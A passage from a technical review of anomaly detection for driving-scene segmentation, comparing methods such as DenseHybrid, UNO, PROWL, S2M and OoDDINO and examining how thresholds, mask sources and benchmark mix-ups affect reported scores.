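Grcić and Šegvić describe the synthetic version as only slightly worse, which is true on the two sets derived from LostAndFound, where it sometimes does better. On AnomalyTrack, however, it loses 26.5 points of AP and its FPR95 more than triples. The synthetic version was still competitive with other methods that used no real negatives, the best of which had an AP of 54.1% on ObstacleTrack.

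Synthetic negatives can work better than real ones, even outside road scenes. In one experiment with everyday photographs, 20 object classes from COCO were known and 60 were unknown. Synthetic negatives gave an FPR95 of 59.7%, lower than the 61.7% for real negatives from ADE20k. Grcić and Šegvić suggest that ADE20k is a poor source of negatives for that task. In a similar experiment with other training images, the real negatives did better, with an FPR95 of 43.0% against 46.8%.

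### UNO: a class for the negatives

Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, keep the idea of two complementary scores but obtain both from one classifier. Many earlier methods train a network to be unsure about negatives. Delić and colleagues object that this mixes up two situations: a pixel can be hard to assign to a known class, or it can look like a known kind of outlier. Their detector, UNO, therefore has K + 1 classes, the K known ones and one for the negatives. Its score is

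UNO = P(negative) − max_k P(k)

where k runs over the known classes. Delić and colleagues call P(negative) the "negative objectness", and the other term measures uncertainty.

Suppose there are three known classes. A clear road pixel with a probability of 0.96 for road and 0.01 for the negative class scores −0.95. A sofa that looks pasted in, with 0.80 for the negative class and at most 0.15 for any known class, scores 0.65. An object unlike any negative might get 0.10 for the negative class and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 for the known ones, which gives a score of −0.30, still far above the road pixel's. Both terms are bounded, so neither can dominate the other as an extreme ln P(outlier) can in DenseHybrid.

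UNO goes back to softmax probabilities, which ignore the overall level of the logits. Delić and colleagues explain why this need not be a serious problem. Each logit is the product of a class's weight vector and the pixel's feature vector, so a shorter feature vector shrinks all logits in proportion. If the feature vector that produced the logits (8, 1, 0) were a quarter as long, they would become (2, 0.25, 0), and the highest probability would drop from 99.9% to 76%. Unfamiliar objects with short feature vectors therefore raise the uncertainty term, while objects whose feature vectors point towards the negative class's weight vector raise the other term. In their experiments, the two terms correlate only weakly.

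For street scenes, UNO uses a network that proposes masks and then classifies each mask as a whole. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) had already found in *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation* that negative data improves EAM, a detector of this type. Such networks have a "no object" class for masks that cover nothing in particular, and Delić and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for putting the negatives in that class. UNO gives the negatives their own class, which makes K + 2 classes in total. A pixel's score is the sum of the UNO scores of all masks, each weighted by how strongly the mask covers the pixel.

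Hölle and colleagues list UNO with an AP of 96.3% and an FPR95 of 2.0% on AnomalyTrack, and 93.2% and 0.2% on ObstacleTrack. The improvement over DenseHybrid cannot be attributed to the new score alone, because the mask-based network is also much stronger.

### A likelihood ratio on DINOv2 features

Hölle and colleagues return to the ratio behind DenseHybrid but drop the logits of the known classes. They ask how much more probable a feature vector z is among outliers than among normal pixels:

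ratio = p_out(z) / p_in(z)

Estimating the two densities separately is difficult in 1,024 dimensions, but a classifier can estimate their ratio directly. If it trains on equal numbers of normal and abnormal vectors and assigns a vector a probability P of being abnormal, Bayes' rule gives the ratio of abnormal to normal density as P / (1 − P). Unequal numbers only multiply every ratio by the same constant.

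The feature vectors come from layer 21 of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and the abnormal ones come from COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes images. The classifier is a network of three small layers that processes one patch at a time. Because the encoder stays frozen, adding the detector cannot worsen the segmentation of known classes.

An ordinary classifier can be very sure of its answer in regions where it has had almost no training examples. Hölle and colleagues therefore use an evidential classifier, which outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, e_out and e_in, and adds 1 to both:

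ratio = (e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1)

With evidence of 100 for "abnormal" and 10 for "normal", the ratio is 101/11 = 9.2. With evidence of 0.1 and 0.01, it is only 1.10/1.01 = 1.09. Without the added 1, the ratio would be 10 in both cases. An extra term in the loss discourages evidence for the wrong answer. A patch unlike anything in training thus ends up with a ratio near 1. This is lower than the ratio for a COCO-like object but higher than the ratio for ordinary road, which is close to 0.

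To illustrate the benefit, Hölle and colleagues train both kinds of classifier to separate two overlapping bell curves, centred at −0.4 and 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1. Far from the centre, the ordinary classifier becomes confident, which they call overconfident, while the evidential one becomes cautious. But confidence is justified in this example, because at 6 one curve is about 122 times as high as the other. Caution is an advantage only if the abnormal objects in the test differ from the abnormal training examples. This is normal on a road, but the toy problem does not include such a difference.

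The road tests do:

| Test set | AP, ordinary | AP, evidential | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 92.6% | 94.2% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| ObstacleTrack | 86.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 73.7% | 80.9% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| RoadAnomaly | 91.3% | 93.0% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9% | 95.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The evidential classifier is better everywhere, and its largest gain is on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose boxes and pallets look least like COCO objects. One would expect this pattern if caution compensates for unsuitable negatives.

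Hölle and colleagues also claim the lowest average FPR95 of all the methods they compare, 2.5%. Their table does not fully support this. It lists UNO's average as 3.5%, but the four UNO values it reports average 2.4%. The evidential classifier averages 2.8% on the same four sets. This result is still impressive because the classifier was trained only on Cityscapes and COCO, while UNO was trained on more data, including street scenes from Vistas and negatives from ADE20k.

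### What real negatives still add

The gap between real and synthetic negatives seems to have narrowed since DenseHybrid. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, compare their detector with others that, by their account, use no explicit OOD data. They list UNO with an AP of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 2.3% on AnomalyTrack, slightly different from the values in Hölle and colleagues' table. Delić and colleagues trained UNO both with real negatives and with patches from a normalising flow, so the two tables probably describe these two versions. On RoadAnomaly, the same pair of tables gives UNO and EAM different values as well:

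| Detector | Test set | AP, with real negatives | AP, without | FPR95, with real negatives | FPR95, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | AnomalyTrack | 96.3% | 96.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| UNO | RoadAnomaly | 85.5% | 82.4% | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| EAM | RoadAnomaly | 69.4% | 66.7% | 7.7% | 13.4% |

If this reading is right, real negatives now add between 0.2 and 3.1 points of AP, compared with the 26.5 points they once added to DenseHybrid on AnomalyTrack. They still reduce false alarms, by almost half for EAM.

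The AP of 94.3% that Reichard and colleagues list for FlowCLAS on AnomalyTrack is weak evidence of how well a detector does without negatives. Their table labels FlowCLAS as a detector without OOD data, but according to Lee and colleagues, who developed it, it owes most of its accuracy to pasted COCO objects.

Even a detector that uses no negatives may have been trained on images of the kinds of objects it is tested on. DINOv2's training images surely included deer and sofas. Reichard and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own detector, whose encoder learned from captioned web images. Negatives add a label, which trains the detector to treat certain familiar things as abnormal on a road.

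It is hard to measure how far that label carries over to new kinds of object. *OpenGAN* (2021) reports that a plain classifier trained with about 50 images containing real outliers beat several methods that used none. In both training and testing, the outliers were Cityscapes pixels that belong to none of the known classes, so the classifier had trained on outliers similar to those in the test. Training with COCO objects similarly exposes a model to the kinds of object in Fishyscapes Static, whose cows, sofas and aeroplanes all belong to COCO classes.

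DenseHybrid's results partly fit the suspicion that overlap between the training negatives and the test objects inflates the scores. Real negatives helped a great deal on AnomalyTrack and Fishyscapes Static, which contain animals and furniture, and hardly at all on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which contains boxes and pallets. ObstacleTrack is an exception. Real negatives raised AP by 23 points there, although many of its obstacles are just as unlike the objects in everyday photographs as those boxes and pallets are. Real objects also have sharper outlines and more varied textures than patches generated by a flow, which could help detect any obstacle, even one whose class is not among the negatives.

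A direct test would sort the test objects by whether their class occurs in the negative data and compute AP for each group. Only the organisers could run this test on AnomalyTrack, because its labels are hidden. Others could run it on RoadAnomaly, since its masks are public and Reichard and colleagues have already labelled its unusual objects by name.

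## Turning pixel scores into objects

Thresholding an anomaly map produces a set of flagged pixels, which rarely has the shape of an object. Suppose a detector scores a deer's back and legs at 0.8, its pale belly at 0.5 and some leaves behind it at 0.6. A threshold of 0.55 flags the leaves and misses the belly, which splits the deer in two. Raising it to 0.7 removes the leaves, but the deer is still split. No threshold isolates the whole deer, because any threshold low enough to include the belly, such as 0.45, also includes the leaves.

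Borders and textures cause much of this noise. A patch that covers part of a roof and part of the sky may match neither class well. When the detector enlarges its patch grid to the size of the image, a row of such patches becomes a band of false alarms along the roof. Foliage and shop windows vary from patch to patch, so some of their patches have no good match even if the class is on the list.

A car's planning software needs to know where obstacles are, how many there are and how wide they are. If the pixels detected on a deer form two separate pieces, the deer looks like two smaller obstacles with a gap between them. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, argue that most software that uses a detector's output needs detections, not scores. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution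 Object*, say that only a narrow range of score thresholds works well, and that finding it takes labelled images of unusual objects, which developers often lack.

One solution is to get object masks from a second system and use the anomaly scores only to judge each mask. The masks have to be class-agnostic, meaning that the second system draws them without classifying the objects.

### Three sources of masks

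PROWL's best results use masks from CutLER, which Wang, Girdhar and colleagues (2023), in *Cut and Learn for Unsupervised Object Detection and Instance Segmentation*, trained without any human labels. Its first stage, MaskCut, finds rough masks using the original DINO encoder. An image of 480 × 480 pixels gives 3,600 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. MaskCut computes the cosine similarity between the key vectors of every pair of patches, sets high similarities to 1 and low ones to almost 0, and looks for the best way to cut the patches into two groups with few strong links between them. It does so by solving

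(D − W)x = λDx

W is the table of similarities, and D is a diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The solution x with the second smallest λ has one number per patch. Patches with a number at or above the average form one group, and the rest form the other. MaskCut generally takes the group containing the most extreme number as the object, with the added criterion that an object should cover fewer than two of the image's four corners. It then excludes that object's patches and repeats the cut, up to three times per image.

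MaskCut's masks are poor, with an AP50 of only 4.9% on COCO. AP50 is the average precision of whole masks, counting a mask as correct if its IoU with a true object is at least 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore train an ordinary object detector on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, using the masks as labels. The training ignores any prediction that has little or no overlap with a MaskCut mask, so the detector isn't penalized for finding an object that MaskCut missed. Three further rounds of training on the detector's own confident predictions raise AP50 to 18.9%. The resulting detector, CutLER, sometimes outlines objects that COCO's human annotators overlooked, such as a streetlight.

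STEGO, the other source that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tried with PROWL, divides the whole image into regions. Hamilton, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation by Distilling Feature Correspondences*, keep a DINO encoder frozen and train a small network that turns each feature vector into a shorter code. In its simplest form, the loss for a pair of images is

loss = −Σ (F_ij − b) · S_ij

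F_ij is the cosine similarity between the DINO features of patches i and j, and S_ij is the similarity between their codes. With b = 0.3, a pair of patches with a feature similarity of 0.8 contributes −0.5 × S_ij, so training pulls their codes together. A pair with a similarity of 0.1 contributes +0.2 × S_ij, so training pushes them apart. K-means then groups the codes into clusters, and a final step aligns the regions with edges and colours in the image.

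STEGO groups pixels by the kind of thing they show, so two crates side by side can end up in one region. Small objects are also difficult because the features form a grid of only 40 × 40. *Uncovering the Inner Workings of STEGO for Safe Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports that a linear classifier separates classes about as well using raw DINO features as using STEGO's codes, while k-means works better on the codes. This suggests that STEGO mainly rearranges what DINO already captures. If DINO's features barely distinguish a crate from asphalt, STEGO is unlikely to separate them.

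The third source is SAM, the network that outlined the generated objects in PROWL's railway test. SAM learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images. Given a point or a box as a prompt, it outlines the object or part at that location. To segment a whole image, a program prompts SAM with a regular grid of points and removes duplicate masks.

### PROWL's majority rule

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues label a whole mask OOD if most of its pixels are OOD, meaning that their scores exceed a threshold (0.55 by default in PROWL). In a mask of 100 pixels, PROWL reports all 100 if 55 exceed the threshold, but none if only 45 do. Lowering the scores of ten pixels from 0.56 to 0.54 can therefore change the output by 100 pixels.

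The rule counts how many pixels exceed the threshold and ignores by how much. Averaging the scores can give the opposite answer:

| Flagged pixels | Their scores | Scores of the other pixels | Majority rule | Average score | Decision by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | OOD | 0.42 | Normal |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Normal | 0.68 | OOD |

An average also needs a threshold, so the final decision can still flip, but the average itself changes smoothly. Lowering ten of 100 pixel scores from 0.56 to 0.54 reduces the average by only 0.002. A planner that received the average could treat a borderline object with caution.

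Apart from exact ties, the majority rule gives the same decision as a threshold on the mask's median score. A few extreme pixels, perhaps from a reflection, therefore cannot determine the result. The rule can fail, however, when one mask covers two things. If a person pushing a strange cart fills 60 of the mask's 100 pixels, the cart's 40 pixels cannot form a majority, however unusual they look. Similarly, if a crate's mask spills over onto a larger area of road, PROWL deletes the crate even though its pixels were correctly flagged.

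### What the masks add on roads

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested three versions of PROWL on road images with public labels:

| Version | AnomalyTrack, AP | AnomalyTrack, IoU | ObstacleTrack, AP | ObstacleTrack, IoU | Fishyscapes Static, AP | Fishyscapes Static, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 45.98% | 38.46% | 11.10% | 6.79% | 61.08% | 39.43% |
| With STEGO | 53.97% | 56.24% | 40.15% | 29.92% | 45.60% | 39.21% |
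| With CutLER | 75.25% | 75.22% | 73.53% | 49.16% | 70.27% | 64.79% |

All three versions use the same prototypes and pixel scores, so the differences come from the masks. On ObstacleTrack, CutLER raises AP by 62 points, so most of the final AP there depends on a network that has no information about which classes are normal. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, even with few images, but comparing these values with other detectors' published scores raises further problems.

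Masks make the scores within an object consistent, and they can also remove false alarms by leaving the background unmasked. STEGO assigns every pixel to some region, so it mainly does the first. CutLER does both, because it tends to leave the sky and distant buildings unmasked, as it did with the distant vegetation on the railway. This may explain much of CutLER's 33-point lead over STEGO on ObstacleTrack, where the pixel version found most of the objects but also flagged a lot of background. But CutLER also separates individual objects, so the lead does not measure the effect of filtering out background alone.

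Flagging every CutLER mask, without using the prototypes, would be a useful baseline. Few of the objects in ObstacleTrack's scored road area are ordinary cars or people, so a detector that reported every object there might score well without distinguishing unusual objects from ordinary ones. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues do not report this baseline, so the prototypes' contribution to the 73.53% is unknown. The prototypes should matter more in normal traffic, where most masks would cover cars and pedestrians.

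Masks can also make the results worse. On Fishyscapes Static, STEGO's masks lowered AP by 15 points. Some of the pasted objects there have textures similar to the background, so STEGO may put them in the same region as their surroundings, where their pixels would be outnumbered under the majority rule.

### Objects without a mask

PROWL with CutLER cannot report an object unless CutLER produces a mask for it, however high the object's pixel scores are. If CutLER produced masks for 80 of 100 unusual objects and the scores were right for 95% of those, the system would find 76, and perfect scores would raise this only to 80.

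CutLER is weakest on small objects. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, Wang and colleagues report an AP of 32.2% for large objects, 6.5% for medium ones and 1.3% for small ones. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, its average recall is 27.5%. Average recall also counts a box as a miss when it fits too loosely, so CutLER doesn't necessarily miss the other 72.5% of objects entirely, but it is still far from outlining everything on a street. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also report failures in images that are too dark.

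CutLER gives every mask a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score for keeping a mask. The best minimum was 0.7 for AnomalyTrack, 0.5 for Fishyscapes Static and 0.2 for ObstacleTrack, whose obstacles are small. A low minimum keeps the masks of small objects such as distant crates, but also spurious masks, for example on road markings or shadows. A nearby deer and a distant crate can appear in the same image from a car's camera, so the car's developers cannot choose the minimum to suit the size of the object. They would have to accept the spurious masks that come with 0.2, the value that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues recommend as a default.

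Missing masks also complicate FPR95. If more than 5% of the OOD pixels lie outside all masks, no threshold on the mask scores can reach 95% recall. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report the false positive rate "at the best TPR (or 95%)", where TPR is the recall. On AnomalyTrack, this rate falls from 26.58% with pixel scores alone to 1.75% with CutLER, but part of the fall could come from measuring the second rate at a lower recall.

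### Likelihood ratios for segments

Shoeb and colleagues use SAM both to outline segments and to describe them. They prompt SAM with a grid of points, discard poor and duplicate masks, and take a 2,048-number vector for each remaining segment from the part of SAM that draws the masks. They then compute the same kind of likelihood ratio as Hölle and colleagues, but for whole segments, using two banks of 10,000 examples each, one of obstacles and one of free road. A segment counts as an obstacle if the ratio is at least 1. The obstacle examples are negative data taken from a test car's recordings of real obstacles, not objects pasted into the scenes. Few other groups have such recordings.

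The method uses a ratio of 1 as its threshold, although the paper says that it needs no predefined threshold. A threshold of 1 is best only if obstacles and free road are equally common. If one segment in 100 is an obstacle, a segment with a ratio of 2 has only about a 2% probability of being one. Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that the rule overestimates obstacles, and prefer this for safety.

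They evaluated three models of the two banks against hidden test labels. The nearest-neighbour version compares the average cosine similarity to the five closest examples in each bank. In the table, coverage is the average sIoU of the true obstacles, and precision is the average share of each predicted component that lies on a true obstacle.

| Detector | Test set | AP | Coverage | Precision | Component F1 |
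|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments, nearest neighbours | ObstacleTrack | 92.0% | 62.9% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Segments, Gaussian mixture | ObstacleTrack | 91.9% | 59.5% | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Segments, normalising flow | ObstacleTrack | 77.1% | 46.5% | 77.5% | 62.7% |
| UNO | ObstacleTrack | 93.2% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| Segments, nearest neighbours | LostAndFound-NoKnown | 83.7% | 49.7% | 95.9% | 72.6% |
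| NFlowJS | LostAndFound-NoKnown | 89.3% | 54.6% | 59.7% | 61.8% |

NFlowJS is a pixel detector trained with synthetic negatives from a normalising flow. The segment method clearly beats it on component F1, but leads UNO by less than a point on ObstacleTrack. Shoeb and colleagues claim that their method outperforms all others on the component measures. This is true of precision and F1, but both UNO and NFlowJS cover more of the true obstacles. Using segments reduces false alarms but also causes the method to miss some obstacles.

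The normalising flow separated the two banks best on the training data but did worst on the test sets, which suggests that it overfitted its 10,000 training examples.

Shoeb and colleagues could not calculate an FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown because more than 5% of the obstacles had no SAM segment of their own. The method treats these obstacles as free road. Small objects can fall between the grid points used to prompt SAM, and a finer grid would need more prompts. Prompting SAM only where another detector is uncertain would reduce computation, but Shoeb and colleagues point out that it would miss any object the detector confidently labels as road.

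### S2M: from scores to box prompts

Zhao and colleagues reverse the order in their method, S2M, which starts with an anomaly map and uses it to choose where to prompt SAM. The map comes from RPL, a pixel detector trained with pasted negatives. An object detector takes the map as input and draws boxes around suspicious areas. SAM outlines the object in each box, and S2M outputs the union of the masks.

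Zhao and colleagues train the box detector on anomaly maps of Cityscapes scenes with COCO objects pasted in. They prompt SAM with boxes instead of points because one misplaced point can make it outline the wrong thing, while a slightly misplaced box usually still contains the object.

| Validation images | IoU, RPL at its best threshold | IoU, S2M |
|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| ObstacleTrack | 28.7% | 67.6% |
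| RoadAnomaly | 51.0% | 58.5% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 36.5% | 70.0% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 15.8% | 30.5% |

The comparison gives RPL an advantage, because Zhao and colleagues picked its threshold for each set using the correct labels. The gain of 39 points on ObstacleTrack is convincing, but the size of the gain on AnomalyTrack is less certain. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the anomaly maps in training, and S2M's IoU on AnomalyTrack was 77.5% with 1% noise, 83.4% with 2% and 74.9% with 3%. Such swings are not surprising with only ten validation images.

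A method that produces better masks can still rank pixels less well. On ObstacleTrack, S2M's AP was 91.7%, compared with 96.9% for RPL, although S2M's FPR95 was slightly lower.

The quality of the outlines seems to matter less than the position of the boxes. Replacing the smallest version of SAM with the largest changed the IoU by less than a point on both Fishyscapes sets. Using anomaly maps from PEBAL, an older pixel detector, had a much larger effect. The IoU on ObstacleTrack was then 40.8%, still far above the 6.7% PEBAL reached alone.

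S2M adds 0.06 seconds to the 0.22 seconds that RPL needs per image. It fails when the anomaly map shows no sign of the object. In two such images, which contained tiny, translucent objects, even the best threshold on RPL's map gave an IoU of 0.03% or less. S2M drew no box, so SAM received no prompt, though it might have been able to outline the objects if it had.

### Scoring the features of boxes

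Other methods start with an ordinary object detector, which returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The detector computes one feature vector for each box, so the distances used for patches also work for boxes. If the vector of a box labelled "car" has a large Mahalanobis distance from those of the cars in the training data, the box probably contains something else.

SIREN (2022) changes the training so that such distances become more informative. It scales the box vectors to length 1 and pulls those of each class towards a common direction. The density of a class then depends on the cosine similarity between a vector and the class's direction, multiplied by a learned factor that is larger for tightly grouped classes. At test time, SIREN can use this density or the distance to the nearest training examples.

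These methods score only the boxes that an object detector passes to them. The detector learns from images in which people have boxed the known classes, and it treats everything else as background. If a crate lay beside the road in a training image, the detector learned not to box it. It may still draw a box around a crate on the road, but with low confidence for every known class, and it normally discards such boxes before they are scored. The objects that reach the anomaly score are therefore mostly those that the detector has mistaken for a known class, such as a deer labelled "horse".

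A high detection rate can hide many misses if it is measured only on the objects the detector has boxed. Suppose the detector boxes 40 of 100 unusual objects and the feature score flags 38 of those. The measured rate is 95%, but the car gets no warning of 62 of the 100 objects.

### OoDDINO: thresholds inside and outside boxes

*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts and is separate from the DINO encoders, to draw boxes around unusual objects. The detector receives the image and three maps showing a segmentation network's predicted classes and uncertainty. A pixel detector such as RPL supplies the anomaly scores. Two small networks then choose one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for those outside, so pixels outside the boxes can still be marked as unusual.

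Suppose the threshold is 0.4 inside a box and 0.75 outside. The deer's belly, which scores 0.5, now counts as part of the deer if the deer has a box. The leaves, which score 0.6, lie outside the box and no longer cause an alarm. A crate that scores 0.9 still causes an alarm even if it has no box.

An ablation by Liu and colleagues gives a measure of what happens without this second chance. In one version, they used Grounding DINO without the uncertainty maps and treated every pixel outside its boxes as normal:

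| Version | RoadAnomaly, AP | AnomalyTrack, AP | ObstacleTrack, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL alone | 71.6% | 88.6% | 96.9% |
| Pixels outside boxes count as normal | 63.3% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| Separate thresholds inside and outside | 76.6% | 89.1% | 97.1% |
| Complete OoDDINO | 87.1% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

Relying on the boxes lowered AP by 8 to 20 points and raised the FPR95 on ObstacleTrack from 0.09% to 15.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missed and false boxes. Using separate thresholds more than made up for the loss, even with the same imperfect detector. The values for AnomalyTrack and ObstacleTrack are probably from the small validation sets, since RPL's results match those that Zhao and colleagues report for these sets.

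On the hidden test labels, OoDDINO improved RPL's component F1 from 30.1% to 56.1% on AnomalyTrack and from 56.6% to 86.5% on ObstacleTrack. With RbA, a detector that flags pixels that match none of the known classes, component F1 also rose on both sets, but on AnomalyTrack AP fell from 90.9% to 85.6% and the coverage of true objects fell from 55.7% to 46.2%. Some of the cleaner output left out parts of the objects, as the segments of Shoeb and colleagues did.

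Small objects are still the hardest to draw boxes around. On RoadAnomaly, the box detector's average precision is 90% for large objects and 49.5% for small ones. The complete system processes 3.5 images per second, compared with 4.6 for RPL alone. At 3.5 images per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about four metres between results.

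## Setting the threshold and reading published results

Developers usually have many ordinary images and few or none of unusual objects, so they have to set the alarm threshold using the ordinary ones.

### A threshold from normal images

To set the threshold, the developer sets aside ordinary images that were not used to train the detector or fill its prototype bank. The images should come from the place where the detector will work, and someone has to confirm that they contain nothing unusual. The developer then runs the complete detector on them, including any masks and smoothing, because each step changes the scores. To accept false alarms on 1% of normal pixels, the developer sets the threshold at the score that 1% of the pixels in these images exceed, then checks that rate on a second batch of ordinary images.

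Counting pixels makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A hundred two-megapixel images contain 200 million pixels, but a single wet road can supply a million of them, and the detector will tend to get these all right or all wrong together. Counting images is safer. For each of n ordinary images, the developer records the highest score of any object in it, and then uses the k-th highest of these n values as the threshold. If new images come from the same source as the old ones, the probability that a new ordinary image causes a false alarm is

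k / (n + 1)

With 999 images and k = 10, the false-alarm rate is 1%. The lowest rate possible with 999 images is 1 in 1,000, with k = 1. A camera that takes ten images per second takes 36,000 in an hour, so even at this rate about 36 images per hour of driving would have false alarms. Consecutive frames look alike, so the false alarms would come in bursts. For the same reason, a thousand frames from one drive provide much less evidence than a thousand images from different streets.

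Counting the images that score above a threshold does not work for pixel-level PROWL, because it rescales scores so that every image's highest score is 1. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues do not give a target false alarm rate for its default threshold of 0.55.

A threshold set this way does not limit how many unusual objects the detector misses, because normal images contain no information about how unusual objects will score. For example, at the 1% setting, a detector that gave every pixel a random score would flag 1% of normal pixels, as intended, but also only 1% of OOD pixels.

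Staged tests can partly fill this gap. If a developer places 30 different objects on a road and the detector finds them all, the true miss rate for objects of that kind is probably below 10%. But the test gives little information about objects the developer did not think of.

Developers can't reuse the threshold behind a published FPR95, because the evaluator found it using labelled OOD pixels and the right threshold may differ on other roads. FPR95 therefore measures how well a detector ranks pixels, but doesn't show how it will perform at a threshold chosen in advance.

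### False alarms when unusual objects are rare

Suppose a two-megapixel image contains an unusual object of 2,000 pixels, and the detector catches 95% of them, or 1,900. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 99,900 of the other 1,998,000 pixels. Precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to the object, is then 1,900 / 101,800, or 1.9%. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, there are about 4,000 false positives and precision is 32%. For precision to reach 50%, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

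In general, if π is the share of pixels that are OOD, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Chan and colleagues report how many OOD and normal pixels their two test sets contain, so the formula also gives the precision there:

| Images | OOD share of scored pixels | Precision if FPR95 is 5% | Precision if FPR95 is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-megapixel example | 0.1% | 1.9% | 32% |
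| ObstacleTrack | 0.3% | 5.5% | 59% |
| AnomalyTrack | 14.4% | 76% | 99% |

An FPR95 of 5% is therefore quite good on AnomalyTrack but nearly useless for detecting a single crate on a long road. Normal driving is harder still, because most images contain no unusual object and every pixel flagged in them is a false positive.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the false pixels are grouped as well as how many there are. Four thousand false pixels can form one patch of about 63 × 63 pixels, which might make the car brake, or they can be scattered specks. The developer can remove the specks by ignoring any group of fewer than 100 pixels, but this would also remove a distant crate that measures 9 × 9 pixels.

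### Open-mIoU: what the alarm costs the segmentation

A false alarm also overwrites a correct label. If the detector flags part of a fence, the car's software loses the information that a fence is there. The usual measure of segmentation accuracy, the mean IoU over the known classes (mIoU), does not count these errors because evaluators compute it without the alarm. On Cityscapes, DenseHybrid's network has an mIoU of 81.0%, compared with 81.4% for the network used by SynBoost, so anomaly detection appears to reduce accuracy very little.

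Grcić and colleagues propose open-mIoU to measure the cost. They set the alarm threshold at 95% recall and let the alarm replace the class label wherever it fires, so that each pixel has one of K + 1 labels. For each known class k they then compute

open-IoU_k = TP_k / (TP_k + FP_k + FN_k)

FN_k now includes pixels of class k that the alarm wrongly flags, and FP_k includes pixels of unusual objects that the alarm misses and the network labels as k. Open-mIoU is the average over the K known classes. It leaves out the "unusual" label so that a perfect alarm would give the same value as ordinary mIoU.

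For example, suppose an image has 100 fence pixels. The network labels 80 of them correctly and wrongly labels 10 other pixels as fence, so the IoU is 80 / 110, or 73%. The alarm flags 15 of the 80 correct pixels and misses 5 pixels of a crate that the network labelled as fence. This leaves 65 correct, 35 missed and 15 false pixels, so the open-IoU is 65 / 115, or 57%.

Open-mIoU requires test images with labels for both the known classes and the unusual objects. Grcić and colleagues used StreetHazards, which they considered the only suitable dataset. They chose the threshold on one simulated town and measured open-mIoU on another, then swapped the towns and averaged the results.

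| Score | AP | FPR95 | mIoU without the alarm | Open-mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 7.5% | 27.9% | 65.0% | 35.1% |
| Largest logit | 11.6% | 22.5% | 65.0% | 41.2% |
| Separate outlier head | 19.7% | 56.2% | 66.6% | 33.9% |
| Training for uncertainty on negatives | 14.6% | 17.7% | 61.7% | 43.8% |
| DenseHybrid | 30.2% | 13.0% | 63.0% | 45.8% |

DenseHybrid had the best open-mIoU but still lost 17 points. If its false alarms removed 13% of every class, open-mIoU would be about 55% before counting the unusual objects it missed. The rest of the loss probably comes from those missed objects and from false alarms on small classes such as poles, which count as much as roads in the average.

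The outlier head has the second-best AP in the table and the best ordinary mIoU, which is computed without the alarm. But it has the worst open-mIoU, and at 95% recall it flags more than half of the normal pixels. An evaluator who looked only at AP and ordinary mIoU would have ranked it far too high.

These results can't be compared with results at a different recall. Reichard and colleagues report that their language-guided detector lowers mIoU on the known classes of BDD-Anomaly, another street dataset, from 64.2% to 62.4%. This is a much smaller loss than DenseHybrid's, but they did not fix recall at 95%, and a detector that flags few pixels lowers mIoU only slightly. Even the StreetHazards results are somewhat optimistic, because Grcić and colleagues set the thresholds using labelled unusual objects from the other town.

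### Which images PROWL and its rivals were scored on

The main table in *Finding Dino* compares PROWL with eight other detectors under the heading "RoadAnomaly". PROWL's own results come from the ten AnomalyTrack images with public labels. At least some of its rivals' results come from the older set of 60 images that is also called RoadAnomaly. One can tell because the same numbers appear under that set in the table by Hölle and colleagues:

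| Detector | AP in *Finding Dino* | AP on RoadAnomaly, 60 images | AP on AnomalyTrack, hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly | 70.9% | 70.9% | 93.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.7% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| RbA | 85.4% | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| PROWL with CutLER | 75.3% (ten AnomalyTrack images) | – | – |

The false positive rates match as well. The 79.8% for cDNP is the rate Galesso and colleagues measured on the 60 images with their smaller encoder.

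This changes the ranking of PROWL and Maskomaly. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues use Maskomaly as their direct baseline and report that PROWL with CutLER beats it by four points of AP. But on AnomalyTrack's hidden test set, Maskomaly's AP is about 93%, 18 points higher than PROWL's. That comparison isn't exact either, because Maskomaly was scored on a hundred images and PROWL on ten. Reichard and colleagues also list an AP of 93.4% for Maskomaly on the public images, but this is so close to the hidden-test result that it may be the same measurement.

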